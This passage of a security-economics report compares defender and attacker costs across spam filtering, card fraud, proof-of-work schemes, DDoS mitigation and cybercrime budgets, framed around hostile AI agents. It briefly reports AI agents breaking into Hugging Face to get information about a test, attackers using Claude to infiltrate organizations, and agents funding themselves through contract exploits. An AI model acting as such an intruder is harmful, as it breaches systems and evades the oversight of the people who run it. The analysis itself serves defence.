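Deterrence also has to prevent more loss than the spending it requires. In the baseline, where the defender loses 8 for each unit of time with an intruder, it barely does. When the prize is ten times as large, it doesn't, and the defender does best to spend about 1.6 units on faster repair and accept a 74% chance of a break-in for each flaw. An average break-in then lasts 0.38 units of time instead of 1.

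### Attackers who don't need a profit

In this model, v can stand for anything an attacker values. A spy may value a government's secrets far above any price they could sell for, and a saboteur may value the damage itself. Agents running on stolen computers may treat compute as nearly free, so that c_A is close to zero. In each case, the threshold can rise beyond what any defender could meet. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, seem to have wanted information about a test, and they weren't paying for their compute, so lower profits would have given them no reason to stop.

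Attackers can have mixed motives. Bloomberg's *AI-hacking threat pushes $130 billion crypto sector to the brink* describes two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 that took almost $600 million, probably with the help of AI. Investigators widely believe that groups linked to North Korea were responsible. Such groups want money, but they presumably have less to fear from foreign police than ordinary criminals do. The article also describes an earlier campaign in which attackers used Claude to try to infiltrate about 30 organizations, including government agencies, where secrets may have mattered more than money.

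If deterrence fails, the defender has to rely on prevention and repair. If the attacker uses all its compute regardless of the return, the race to find each flaw works as it does when both sides fuzz a program continuously. The defender has to search nine times as fast as the attacker to hold the attacker's chance of finding a flaw first to 10%, and 99 times as fast to hold it to 1%.

Faster repair can replace much of that compute when the damage builds up over time. If a defender repairs ten times as quickly as before, searching nine times as fast as the attacker reduces an intruder's expected time in the system as much as searching 99 times as fast would at the old repair speed. Faster repair doesn't help if the harm is immediate, as with a blackout or a stolen secret.

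Hostile agents with goals other than money still need profits if they have to pay for their own servers. In the test on new contracts, the average exploit brought in $1,847, enough to scan about 1,500 more contracts and find slightly more than one new flaw, so an agent could barely support itself this way. If owners had fixed half of the flaws first, each theft would have paid for only about half of the next one, and the agent would soon have run out of money. A government, however, could keep paying for its agents at a loss.

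## What do spam filtering and fraud detection show?

Like the thieves who attack smart contracts, spammers and card thieves usually need to make a profit, and they have faced automated defenses for decades. Email providers and banks have to check every message and purchase, much as a company looking for an intruder has to check every login. They keep the workload manageable by rejecting most attacks with very little computation and letting some others succeed.

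### How a mail filter saves compute

Microsoft divides the filter for its business email into four layers, and a message normally passes through them in this order:

1. Edge protection checks the machine that is trying to deliver the message. The filter looks up the machine's internet address and domain name in lists of known spam sources, then refuses or slows down the bad ones.
2. Sender intelligence checks whether the sender is genuine. For example, the filter looks for a valid digital signature and for signs that someone has taken over the account.
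3. Content filtering examines the text, links and attachments, often with a machine learning model.
4. Post-delivery protection can remove a message from an inbox if it later turns out to be harmful.

The first two layers do little more than look up a few records, so they use almost no compute. Suppose a provider receives 650,000 spam messages and 350,000 legitimate ones a day, and its content model uses 1,000 tokens to read each message. Reading every message would take a billion tokens a day. If the first two layers reject 95% of the spam, the model reads only 382,500 messages a day, more than 90% of them legitimate.

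If the spammers use 500 tokens to write each message, the average ratio of defensive to offensive compute is about 1.2. But each extra spam message adds only 50 tokens to the provider's work on average, because 19 out of 20 never reach the model, so the marginal ratio is 0.1. If the spammers send ten times as many messages, the average ratio falls to 0.2.

According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. At that rate, up to 10,000 spam messages a minute could still get through, or about 14 million a day. The 99.9% is Google's own figure, and achieving a high block rate can mean blocking legitimate mail too.

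The later layers still process a large volume. Google scans more than 300 billion attachments a week, or about 500,000 a second. It reports that 63% of the malicious documents it blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of known bad files would miss many of them.

### A spam campaign measured from the inside

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how many messages a spammer has to send for each success. They infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). Storm's master servers sent address lists and message templates to the hijacked computers through intermediate machines. The researchers ran eight of these machines and changed the links in the templates passing through, so that anyone who clicked reached a copy of the spammers' website.

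One copy imitated an online pharmacy, and the researchers counted a sale when a visitor tried to check out. The other imitated a greeting card site that Storm used to spread malware, but offered a harmless program instead. The researchers counted an infection when someone ran that program.

| | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
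| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Sales or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |

The pharmacy campaign made one sale per 12.4 million messages, and the two malware campaigns together infected one computer per 230,000. About three-quarters of all messages never got past the receiving mail server, for reasons such as invalid addresses and blocklists. Of the hijacked computers that reported their deliveries, 81% appeared on one blocklist. Most of those were on it before the researchers saw them receive any instructions, and the rest were typically added within an hour and a half.

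Content filters then caught most of what remained. In the researchers' test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached a Gmail inbox and none reached a Hotmail inbox. A commercial filter at their university let through about one in 760.

The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88. Paying someone else to send that much spam would have cost more than $25,000, so Kanich and colleagues suspect that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves on computers they had already hijacked. They estimate that the whole campaign, of which they saw about 1.5%, could have earned $3.5 million a year before costs. That is tiny compared with the multi-billion-dollar industry that worked to block this and other spam. They warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns.

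Filtering didn't stop Storm, but it helped to make spam so unproductive that only someone with nearly free computers could profit from it.

### What if a model writes the messages?

*UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report* (Tennant, 2026) attributes much of the growth in British fraud in 2025 to criminals' use of AI. Its figures are weak evidence for this because they show rising losses from investment, purchase and romance scams without separating scams that used AI from those that didn't.

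Storm's results allow a rough estimate of when AI-written messages would be profitable. Suppose sending a million messages costs $80, about the price in 2008, and a model writes a different message for each recipient using 2,000 tokens at $1 per million tokens. A million messages then cost $2,080. A spammer who earns $50 per sale would need about 42 sales per million messages to break even, more than 500 times the rate in Storm's pharmacy campaign.

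An intruder who values a foothold in a company at $10,000 would need one success per 4.8 million messages to break even on the cost of writing them. Storm's malware campaigns succeeded about 20 times as often in 2008, without tailoring messages to anyone. Filters have changed since then, but the cost of writing is unlikely to deter anyone who wants access to a valuable network.

AI also makes it easy to vary the wording, which weakens filters that look for repeated text. Storm's software already did this with templates. New wording doesn't help a message get past the first two layers, because they check the sender. An attacker who has taken over an honest person's account can pass both, and then the content model has to check the message itself. In the example, the model uses 1,000 tokens to check a message that took 2,000 to write, so checking each hostile message still takes less compute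 than creating it.

### Why banks let some fraud through

When someone pays by card, the bank that issued the card has to approve or decline the purchase almost at once. Its software estimates the chance of fraud from features such as the amount, the type of shop, the country, the device, and how much the purchase differs from the customer's usual spending. The software learns from past purchases, including those that customers disputed. After a dispute, the bank can take the money back from the merchant, which is called a chargeback. Chargebacks also provide training data, but often weeks after the purchase.

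The bank then needs a threshold. Let p be the chance that a purchase is fraudulent, L the loss if the bank approves a fraudulent one, and c the cost of declining an honest customer, who may switch to another card. Declining is better when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which means that

p > c / (c + L)

If a fraud would lose a bank $100 and declining an honest customer costs it $5, the bank should decline a purchase only when the chance of fraud is above 4.8%. It should approve purchases with a 4% chance of fraud, even though it will lose money on one in 25 of them. For a $1,000 purchase, the threshold falls to 0.5%. In doubtful cases, banks can also ask customers for more proof, such as a code sent to their phone.

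An example with invented numbers shows why catching more thieves may not pay. Out of a million purchases, 440 are attempted thefts of $100 each. A bank's fraud software stops 70% of the thefts and wrongly declines 0.1% of honest purchases, which prevents $30,800 of theft and costs $5,000 in lost business. If stopping 90% meant declining 1% of honest purchases, the bank would prevent another $8,800 of theft but lose about $45,000 more in business, so it would do better to let those additional thefts succeed. More compute would help only if it made the software better at telling thieves from customers.

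Published fraud rates fit this pattern of steady losses. The European Union's banking regulator, EBA (2025), and the European Central Bank report that fraud stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments in 2024. The total still rose from €3.5 billion to €4.2 billion, and card losses rose 29% to €1.3 billion, so one kind of fraud can grow rapidly while the overall rate stays steady. In Greece, one in 7,600 card transactions was fraudulent in 2025, according to central bank figures reported by Ellada24. Losses were €22.6 million, or about 0.02% of card spending, almost the same amount as the year before.

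British banks stopped about 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to steal without the customer's authorization in 2025, according to Neopay (2026). Criminals stole the rest, £703 million. Losses per case were usually small, averaging about £130 for online purchases with stolen card details, based on figures from the banks' trade body, UK Finance (2026). FF News cites UK Finance research that customers get a full refund in more than 98% of unauthorized cases.

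Requiring extra proof of identity seems to reduce fraud. The EBA found that card fraud was 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the European Economic Area, where the law doesn't require this proof. But criminals have turned to persuading people to make the payments themselves. In Britain, losses from this kind of fraud rose 19% to £576 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorized payments fell 5%, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026). An intruder who can't get past a technical check may likewise persuade an employee to approve the login.

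### Making senders pay in compute

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed making email senders solve a computational puzzle instead of paying a fee. In the best-known version, Adam Back's hashcash, the sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and a trial number, and runs them through a function that produces an unpredictable string of digits. It keeps trying new numbers until the result starts with enough zeros. This can take many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with a single calculation. Solving one puzzle should hardly burden an ordinary sender, but a spammer would have to solve millions.

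Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be, first for spammers who bought their own computers. A spammer who needed about $2 a day per machine to cover costs and labor, and could charge up to 0.1 cents per message, would have to send 2,000 messages a day. To prevent that, each puzzle would have to take 43 seconds. The average computer sent only about 60 messages a day, not counting mailing lists. But spammers could buy fast machines, and even the best puzzles took four times as long on slow computers, so honest senders with slow computers could send only about eight times the average.

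The results were worse with hijacked computers. If spammers controlled a million of them, holding spam to 1% of honest email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, with a 346-second puzzle for each message. Laurie and Clayton compared both limits with the habits of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. If the limits were spread evenly over the day, the stricter one would have affected 13% of customers during their busiest hours, and the looser one would have affected 5%.

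Their figures also imply an exchange ratio that they don't calculate. With 346-second puzzles, 260 million honest computers sending 60 messages a day would spend about 62 times as much computing time as the spammers' million machines. The ratio is high because every message takes the same computing time, and honest senders send far more messages than the spammers can. It would rise as the scheme blocked more spam, reaching about 620 if spam fell to 0.1% of honest email.

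CircleID reports that Dwork herself later agreed that hijacked computers made proof of work unusable. Laurie (2004), in *Proof-of-work analysis*, told Adam Back that the figures showed the method "cannot be a complete solution in itself". By then Back was using hashcash to keep filters from blocking honest messages, and didn't require it from every sender.

Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes requiring puzzles only for messages that a spam filter has flagged. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of honest messages, the ratio of 62 would fall to about 0.6. But the recipient would need a good filter first, so the puzzles would supplement detection rather than replace it.

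### Can a defense cost attackers thousands of times more?

*Security Without Detection* (Singh, Roy and Pushkala, 2025), a preprint, claims a far better ratio for a similar idea. It proposes protecting small internet-connected devices, such as sensors, with puzzles, decoys, delays and padded replies. In its main example, 10,000 attempts cost the attacker $147 and the defender half a cent. The defender's advantage is about 29,000 to 1, an exchange ratio of about 0.00003. In tests on 20 devices, the defender's costs were much higher, and the advantage fell to between 174 and 521 to 1.

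Nearly all of the attacker's cost is waiting time, which Singh and colleagues price at $50 an hour, based on what criminals charge for their services. Nobody has to be paid while an AI agent waits, and its controller can run other agents in the meantime. In the published algorithm, the delay also applies only after a wrong answer to a puzzle, so an agent that solved every puzzle would never wait.

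The remaining cost is solving the puzzles, which the paper puts at $3.20, but its own formula gives only about $0.32. The formula for waiting time gives $1,444, not the $144 stated, so the errors don't all favor the defense. At the processor speed the paper assumes, one computer could solve all the puzzles in about 14 seconds. The defense cost $0.82 in the test against password guessing. If that test also involved 10,000 attempts and waiting was free, the defender would have spent about 2.6 times as much as the attacker.

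The defense showed some benefit in tests. With it in place, only 8% of attempts to steal data succeeded, but 62% of password-guessing attacks still did. It slowed a simple attacker 32-fold, but slowed one that combined several countermeasures about fourfold. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the defense is poorly suited to attacks that need only one request, to insiders, and to governments with very large budgets. Those exceptions cover much of what a capable AI agent might try.

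### What carries over to AI intruders

An email provider that handles millions of accounts can recognize a bad sender after a few messages and protect everyone else. Companies could do the same with hostile agents if they quickly shared records of attempted break-ins. Suppose an agent tries a different company every minute, with a 0.1% chance of getting into each. If every company blocks its server after 90 minutes, about as long as it took to blocklist a new Storm machine, the agent has about a 9% chance of at least one success. If it can continue for a whole day, the chance is 76%. The attacker can switch servers, but then needs a supply of servers with no bad history.

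First checks that take little compute, such as rejecting logins from unknown devices, can also be used against hostile AI agents, but they do little against an agent using an employee's password on the employee's own computer.

The bank's tolerance of losses carries over much less well. A theft rate of 30% is acceptable when the typical loss is £130 and the customer gets it back, but nobody can undo a blackout or the theft of a secret. If one intrusion would cost $10 million and wrongly blocking a login costs $5, the bank's formula would block any login with more than a one in two million chance of being hostile. The average login is 20 times as risky as that in the earlier example of a company with ten hostile logins among a million a day. The company would have to block every login that it couldn't show to be much safer than average.

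The number of successes an attacker needs matters just as much. Filters that cut Storm's results by another 99% would have left it with less than one pharmacy sale in the measured campaign, probably ending the business. They would also have cut its 541 infections to about five, but an intruder who can use any infected computer needs only one. An intruder who wants to get into a particular company would have a harder time. At Storm's original rate, sending one message to each of 10,000 employees would infect 0.04 computers on average. The intruder would need better messages, and sending more would make the campaign easier to notice.

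## What does DDoS mitigation show about pooled capacity?

Email providers protect their customers mainly by sharing information, such as lists of bad senders. Companies that defend against distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks also share capacity. In a DDoS attack, thousands or millions of machines, often hijacked devices in a botnet, send traffic to a target until its internet connection is full or its servers can't keep up, so legitimate visitors can't get through. These attacks use bandwidth and ordinary processing power, not AI compute, but they show when having more capacity than the attacker is enough to stop an attack.

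### Floods of traffic and floods of requests

A flood of raw traffic fills the target's connection with data, and the content of the data doesn't matter. Engineers measure these floods in gigabits or terabits per second (Gbps or Tbps), where 1 Tbps is 1,000 Gbps. A flood of very small packets can overload routers and firewalls before the connection is full, because these devices have to process each packet.

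Attackers can enlarge a flood by amplification. They send small queries to public servers, such as those that look up the internet addresses of websites, and forge the return address so that the much larger replies go to the victim. In one common method, the replies are tens to hundreds of times the size of the queries, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites. At 50 times, 20 Gbps of queries produces a flood of 1 Tbps. Internet providers can block packets with forged return addresses, but KrebsOnSecurity (2016), the blog of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that many have economic reasons not to.

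A flood of requests needs less bandwidth because each request makes the target do a lot of processing, such as searching a shop's catalog. Suppose sending a request takes 0.2 milliseconds of processor time and answering it takes 20 milliseconds. A site that answers every request then uses 100 times as much processor time as the attacker. If a filter can reject each hostile request in 0.02 milliseconds, the defender uses only a tenth as much processor time as the attacker.

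### How a provider absorbs a flood

All traffic to a protected website goes first to the mitigation provider's servers. The provider announces the same internet address from many sites around the world, a technique called anycast, and routers usually send each packet to a nearby site. Packets from a hijacked television in Brazil and a hijacked camera in Vietnam therefore arrive at different sites, even if both devices attack the same address. CyberInsider's *Aisuru botnet shatters DDoS record with new 29.7 Tbps attack* credits anycast and automatic filters with absorbing a flood from 113 countries.

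The filters have to use very little computation per packet. Cloudflare's *500 Tbps of capacity* (2026) explains that every server samples its incoming traffic, lists the heaviest sources, and shares the list with the other servers at its site. When the software detects an attack, it creates a rule that matches the hostile packets. The server then drops those packets as they arrive, before the customer's website or any other program has to process them. The rule reaches Cloudflare's servers everywhere else within seconds. A load balancer divides the remaining traffic among working servers.

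People are too slow to stop DDoS attacks by hand. Of the 18.2 million network attacks that Cloudflare blocked from July to September, 96% ended in under ten minutes (Cloudflare, 2026).

### The ratio for the largest attack

The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 Tbps and lasted 35 seconds. Cloudflare's reports on the first nine months of 2026 mention no larger one, and they give the company's capacity as 500 Tbps. Dividing the two gives

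capacity ratio = 500 / 31.4 ≈ 16

This is an available ratio, measured in bandwidth, and it is somewhat too high. The 500 Tbps is the total capacity of Cloudflare's outside connections, including the part that carries ordinary traffic. Cloudflare also announced that it had passed 500 Tbps in April 2026, months after the attack. If ordinary traffic took up 100 Tbps, the ratio would be about 13.

Absorbing a flood sent without amplification takes about as much free bandwidth as the flood itself, so the required ratio, R, is about 1. If the attacker amplifies the traffic 50-fold, R is about 50 relative to the bandwidth the attacker uses.

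The free bandwidth also has to be where the flood arrives. Cloudflare's 500 Tbps of capacity is spread over more than 330 cities, an average of about 1.5 Tbps per city, so the record attack would have filled the connections of about 21 average cities. Anycast works well against botnets because their devices are scattered, which spreads the traffic across many sites. An attacker with powerful servers in one region might overload the nearest sites while most of Cloudflare's capacity sat unused. ITPro's *Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control* (2026) notes that a few thousand hijacked cloud servers can send more traffic than millions of household devices. Hostile AI agents already running in data centers would have similarly fast connections.

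A ratio of 16 may not last, either. *Defending the Internet* (Yoachimik, 2025) reports a record attack of 7.3 Tbps in mid-May 2025. The record more than quadrupled before the end of the year, and two more fourfold increases would bring it to about 500 Tbps.

Police can reduce the attackers' capacity, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In March 2026, they took down the control servers of four large botnets. Cloudflare counted 130 network attacks above 1 Tbps in the first quarter, 805 in the second and 251 in the third. Cloudflare suggests that the takedown may explain the third-quarter drop, but attacks rose sixfold in the quarter right after the takedown.

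### What changed after 2016

In September 2016, about 24,000 devices infected with the Mirai malware attacked Krebs's blog with 623 Gbps of traffic, according to Akamai figures published by KrebsOnSecurity (2016). Akamai, which protected the blog for free, had never seen an attack above 363 Gbps. It asked Krebs to leave when the attack began to cause problems for paying customers, and the blog was offline for nearly four days. Another company offered similar protection for $150,000 to $200,000 a year. Google then took the blog into Project Shield, its free service for news and human rights sites.

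In May 2025, an attack ten times as large, at 6.3 Tbps, hit the same blog. According to *How Project Shield Stopped a 6.3 Tbps DDoS Attack Against KrebsOnSecurity*, Google filtered the traffic at the edge of its network and the blog stayed online. Krebs had moved to Google's pool, which had enough capacity, and Google was willing to protect him for free.

A month after the first attack on Krebs, Mirai devices attacked Dyn, a company that answered address lookups for sites such as Twitter, Netflix and PayPal. Dyn estimated that up to 100,000 devices took part and that traffic reached 40 to 50 times its normal volume, according to Threatpost. Legitimate computers added to the load by repeating failed lookups. At the height of the attack, Dyn failed to answer lookups from about 75% of the monitoring points used in Kephart's *The DDoS Attack on Dyn's DNS Infrastructure*.

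Most of Dyn's customers may not have been the attacker's targets. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) reports that some attack commands targeted Dyn and Sony's PlayStation network together, while others targeted gaming companies. It concludes that the attacker was probably after gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. Sharing a provider can therefore leave a customer worse off if the provider can't absorb an attack on someone else.

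The record attack of 2025 was 50 times as large as the 2016 attack on Krebs. Cloudflare says it blocked the 2025 attack without alerting an engineer. In early 2025, it also blocked an 18-day campaign of about 13.5 million attacks that its staff discovered only while preparing a quarterly report. Cloudflare sells this protection, so it has a reason to publicize its successes.

### Why 1,000 customers don't need 1,000 defenses

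Even a site with many enemies spends little time under attack. Krebs's blog received 269 attacks in a little over four years with Akamai, or one every five or six days. If each lasted ten minutes, the blog was under attack about 0.12% of the time.

Suppose M customers each face this rate of attack, all attacks are the same size, and one unit of capacity absorbs one attack. The average number of attacks under way at once is λ = 0.0012M. If the attacks come at independent times, the chance of exactly n at once is

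e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

The table shows how much shared capacity would leave the pool short for less than an hour a year.

| Customers (M) | Units needed with separate defenses | Units needed with a shared defense |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 27 |

If every attack were as large as the record of 31.4 Tbps, 1,000 customers with separate defenses would need 31,400 Tbps of capacity in total. A shared defense would need about 220 Tbps, which is less than half of Cloudflare's capacity.

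Real attacks don't come at independent times. In December 2025, one botnet launched 902 very large attacks on Cloudflare and its customers, about 53 a day. But the pool can shift capacity to whichever customers need it, so splitting an attack among them doesn't help the attacker. A botnet that can send 31.4 Tbps in total can send only 314 Gbps to each of 100 targets. The pool would risk running out of capacity only if several of the largest botnets attacked together, or if one grew much larger.

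Most of the pool's capacity isn't needed for defense at any given moment. Cloudflare blocked 272.6 petabytes (million gigabytes) of network attack traffic from July to September 2026, an average of about 0.27 Tbps, or 0.05% of its 500 Tbps capacity. If a company built that much capacity only to stop attacks, nearly all of it would sit idle on average. Cloudflare can use the same connections to deliver its customers' web pages, so only part of their cost has to be charged to defense.

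### Outages, outsiders and damage on the way

Cloudflare protects more than 20% of the web, so its own mistakes can do as much damage as an attack. On November 18, 2025, a Cloudflare configuration error made ChatGPT, X, Spotify and many other services unavailable for several hours, according to Breached Company. The failure looked so much like an attack that staff first investigated a botnet, IDM's *DDoS attack surge threatens critical infrastructure* reports. It was a common failure, as the term is used for layered defenses, and extra bandwidth would not have prevented it. A customer can reduce the risk by keeping a second provider ready, but must pay for and maintain both.

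Pooling also does nothing for anyone outside the pool. Cloudflare estimates that 0.1 Gbps is enough to overwhelm a server or website and that 100 Gbps can knock most unprotected data centers offline. The record attack was 314 times that second figure. Many internet providers don't provide the missing protection. Help Net Security's *DDoS attacks can knock services offline before links reach capacity* (2026) reports that service providers acted against only 23% of the attacks the security company Netscout observed in the first half of 2026. Providers often protect their shared equipment first and sell protection for individual customers as a separate service.

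A flood can do harm before it reaches the pool. Netscout found that attacks had overwhelmed individual cards inside routers that lacked protection, disconnecting customers who were not targets. Traffic leaving or crossing a network can also slow it down. Cloudflare's chief executive told TechNewsWorld that during the 2016 attack on Krebs's blog, networks along the route seemed to have become so congested that they dropped packets. Filtering close to the source reduces this damage but requires help from networks that may not belong to the provider or have any contract with the victim.

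### Why intrusion is harder to pool against

A flood of raw traffic has to be large to work, which makes it easy to notice. The packets are also interchangeable, so the defender doesn't have to stop any particular one. Suppose a website can handle 100 Mbps of junk traffic, and a filter lets through 10,000 hostile packets a second, each of 4,000 bits. That adds up to only 40 Mbps, so the site stays online. But if a filter against intruders let through 10,000 hostile messages a second, any one of them might exploit a flaw and give the attacker a foothold.

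Dropped packets leave nothing to repair. When a flood gets through, services may take hours or days to recover fully, but the attacker hasn't gained access to any machine. After an intrusion, the defender has to find out what the intruder accessed or changed, and extra bandwidth doesn't help with that.

Floods of requests have more in common with intrusion because each request can look normal. Dyn had trouble telling hostile lookups from legitimate ones, according to Telecompetitor. AI is making this harder for websites as well. AI crawlers and agents account for more than 4% of the web page requests Cloudflare receives, and some fetch pages so fast that the company has difficulty telling them from attacks. One of its checks compares how a visitor sets up an encrypted connection with how the browser it claims to be would do it. An AI agent that controls a real browser would presumably pass.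 But an attacker still needs a very large number of requests to overload a big provider, and that volume may reveal the attack even when each request looks normal.

Attackers can also combine a flood with an intrusion. The mitigation company Link11 described attackers who flooded two web domains while quietly testing for flaws that would let them send commands to a database or run code in visitors' browsers. According to ITPro, the defenders noticed the tests only because the attackers had used the same internet addresses for both the flood and the tests. More capacity to absorb the flood wouldn't have stopped the tests.

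## What do security budgets and attacker revenues say about the ratio?

Engineers can measure a DDoS attack and the defense against it in the same unit, terabits per second. For most other attacks, the only published totals are in money. Dividing published figures for what defenders spend by those for what criminals take or victims lose gives ratios from about 0.1 to more than 20,000, but none of these is an exchange ratio in compute.

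### Four kinds of cost

In 2011, a report for the British government put the country's losses from cybercrime at £27 billion a year, and few experts believed it. The Ministry of Defence asked for something better. In response, Anderson, Barton and colleagues, in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012), sorted the money into four categories:

- Criminal revenue is everything criminals take in, before their expenses.
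- Direct losses are what victims lose, including the time they spend recovering their accounts.
- Indirect losses arise because the crime exists, whether or not any particular attempt succeeds. For example, some customers avoid online banking, so banks have to keep more branches open.
- Defense costs include spam filters, antivirus software, fraud detection and police, as well as the nuisance of honest messages that a filter blocks.

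The cost to society is the sum of direct losses, indirect losses and defense costs. Adding criminal revenue would count stolen money twice.

The ratio depends heavily on whether the denominator is attackers' revenue or victims' losses. A thief who steals copper wire from a railway may earn a small amount of cash but cause tens of thousands of pounds of damage. Anderson and colleagues find that online criminals also earn much less than their victims lose. Dividing by revenue therefore gives a higher ratio than dividing by losses.

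### One botnet against the world's spam filters

According to the paper, the botnet behind a third of the spam sent in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion preventing spam. The ratio of prevention spending to the botnet's revenue is about 370.

The $2.7 million appears to come from Krebs on Security (2012), which used leaked sales records to trace the earnings of the spammer probably behind the Grum botnet. He and his partners earned that amount over three years, or $0.9 million a year, which raises the ratio to about 1,100. But the filters also had to stop the two-thirds of spam that Grum didn't send. If other spammers earned as much per message, they and Grum together made $2.7 million a year, which brings the ratio back to 370.

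Other spammers probably earned much more. Anderson and colleagues estimate that online sales of counterfeit drugs, the main product in spam, came to $288 million in 2010. They based this on leaked records and on the order numbers researchers received when buying drugs from the sellers. If all those sales are counted as revenue, the ratio is only 3.5. Advertisers, including spammers, kept 35 to 40% of the money, and counting only their share raises the ratio to 9 or 10. Some advertisers brought in customers by manipulating search engines instead of sending spam, so the true ratio is somewhat higher.

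The billion-dollar figure is uncertain too. The paper mentions a 2005 estimate of $1.31 billion for the content filtering market, but those products also block more than spam.

### Ratios for other crimes

The paper's worldwide estimates, mostly for 2010, give much lower ratios for bank and card fraud.

| Crime | Defense spending | Criminals' takings or direct losses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card fraud | $2.4 billion | $9.2 billion | 0.26 |
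| Online banking fraud | $1 billion | $0.69 billion | 1.4 |

Anderson and colleagues estimated the card fraud losses by scaling up British figures using Britain's share of the world economy, and they say readers should treat this scaling with the utmost caution. The defense figure covers only card terminals, because much of the rest of the payment system exists to process payments rather than to secure them.

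For crimes that exist only because of the internet, such as fake antivirus software, the paper concludes that indirect losses and defense costs are at least ten times what criminals earn. A 2019 follow-up by most of the same team, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, found that these crimes cost each citizen tens of cents a year, while defending against the tools behind them cost tens of dollars. That suggests a ratio of about 100, but the same defenses also protect against payment fraud, which costs each citizen tens of dollars a year. Including payment fraud lowers the ratio to about 1. In the 2019 talk *Plus Ça Change*, Clayton, one of the researchers, rounds the 2012 results to $100 of defense per person against 10 cents of cybercrime, or 1,000 to 1.

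Both papers recommend spending less on prevention and more on catching criminals. In the 2012 estimates, the world spent $3.4 billion on antivirus software and $400 million on law enforcement. A few gangs are behind many attacks, so arresting one protects all its future victims, much as a copied fix protects every machine that runs the same software.

### Infecting a computer and cleaning it

Prices in the 2012 paper come closer to an exchange ratio. Criminals could pay $130 to have malware installed on 1,000 computers in the United States, or 13 cents each. *Measuring Cybercrime* (Clayton, 2012), a talk about the paper, cites an estimate of $100 to clean one infected computer, though Clayton considers it too high. At that price, the defender spends about 770 times as much to clean a computer as the attacker spends to infect it.

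Automation makes cleaning much cheaper. In its first year, a German call center notified about 315,000 people that their computers were infected, and most of them ran an automatic cleaning tool. The center cost about €2 million, or roughly €6 per person notified, still more than 50 times the 13 cents.

This is a marginal ratio for a clear outcome, getting one computer back from the attacker, but that outcome may not last. Replacing all 20,000 computers in a botnet at 13 cents each would cost its owner $2,600. The paper cites an upper estimate of $190 a week for such a botnet's revenue, and at that rate the owner would recover the $2,600 in about 14 weeks.

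### Security spending since 2019

Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* cites an estimate of $119 billion for the security market in 2019. The table divides that figure by several estimates of losses or criminal revenue.

| Losses or revenue | Amount | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One firm's estimate of all cybercrime costs, 2019 | $1 trillion | 0.12 |
| Losses reported to the FBI, 2019 | $3.5 billion | 34 |
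| Thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges, 2018 | $1 billion | 120 |
| Ransomware revenue, yearly average for 2015–2017 | $5 million | 22,000 |

*Estimating the cost of pure cybercrime to Australian individuals* (Australian Institute of Criminology, 2021) reports the FBI total, which adds up the losses that victims reported to the bureau's complaint center. Most of these victims live in the United States, while the $119 billion covers the whole world, so the ratio of 34 is too high. The FBI total rose to $4.2 billion in 2020. The last two rows use figures from Clayton's 2019 talk and compare the whole security market with a single crime. The ratio of 22,000 is so high mostly because companies buy security against many things besides ransomware.

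Spending has grown since then. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a projection by the research firm Gartner that the world would spend $213 billion on security in 2025, or about $580 million a day. The two cryptocurrency thefts in April 2026 took almost $600 million, about as much as one day of that spending.

### Which way do the errors push?

The money ratio is higher than the compute ratio for several reasons. Most obviously, security budgets also pay for staff, training, insurance and proof of compliance. Anderson and colleagues count lost working time as a cost of patching. Each time Google patched the core of the operating system on its employees' computers, the restarts cost it more than $1 million.

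Criminals also use computers they don't pay for. The paper cites an upper limit of 50 cents a year for what a botnet's owner earned from each hijacked computer, which wouldn't cover the computer's electricity. Attackers therefore have far more computing power than they could buy with their revenue.

Revenue also leaves out attacks that failed. The FBI said one gang tried to steal $220 million from bank accounts and got $70 million. Dividing by the amount it tried to steal, instead of the amount it got, would cut the ratio by about two-thirds. Attacks that nobody launched because the defenses looked too strong don't appear in the figures at all.

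Spies and saboteurs may earn nothing, but companies still have to defend against them. Clayton puts the damage from two destructive pieces of malware, WannaCry and NotPetya, at perhaps $1 billion to $2 billion. States released some of this malware, including NotPetya, and its purpose wasn't to make money. Governments can also spend heavily on attacks. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for a single iPhone zero-day in 2024. The ratio is higher because criminal revenue leaves out this spending and because some losses go unreported.

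Other errors make the ratio too low. A profitable criminal earns more than an attack costs, so revenue overstates spending on attacks. In the drug trade, a fifth of sales revenue went to suppliers and shipping. If the advertisers' share better measures what the sellers spent on reaching victims, dividing by total sales makes the ratio about 2.5 times too low.

Surveys can greatly overstate losses. In an example from Florêncio and Herley that Clayton cites, one person in a survey of 1,000 reports losing $50,000. That averages $50 per person, so scaling up to 200 million adults turns this one answer into an estimated loss of $10 billion. *Sizing cybercrime* (2015) also warns against relying on surveys with doubtful methods, and quotes Ross Anderson's advice to "stop wasting money on measuring cybercrime" and spend it on the police.

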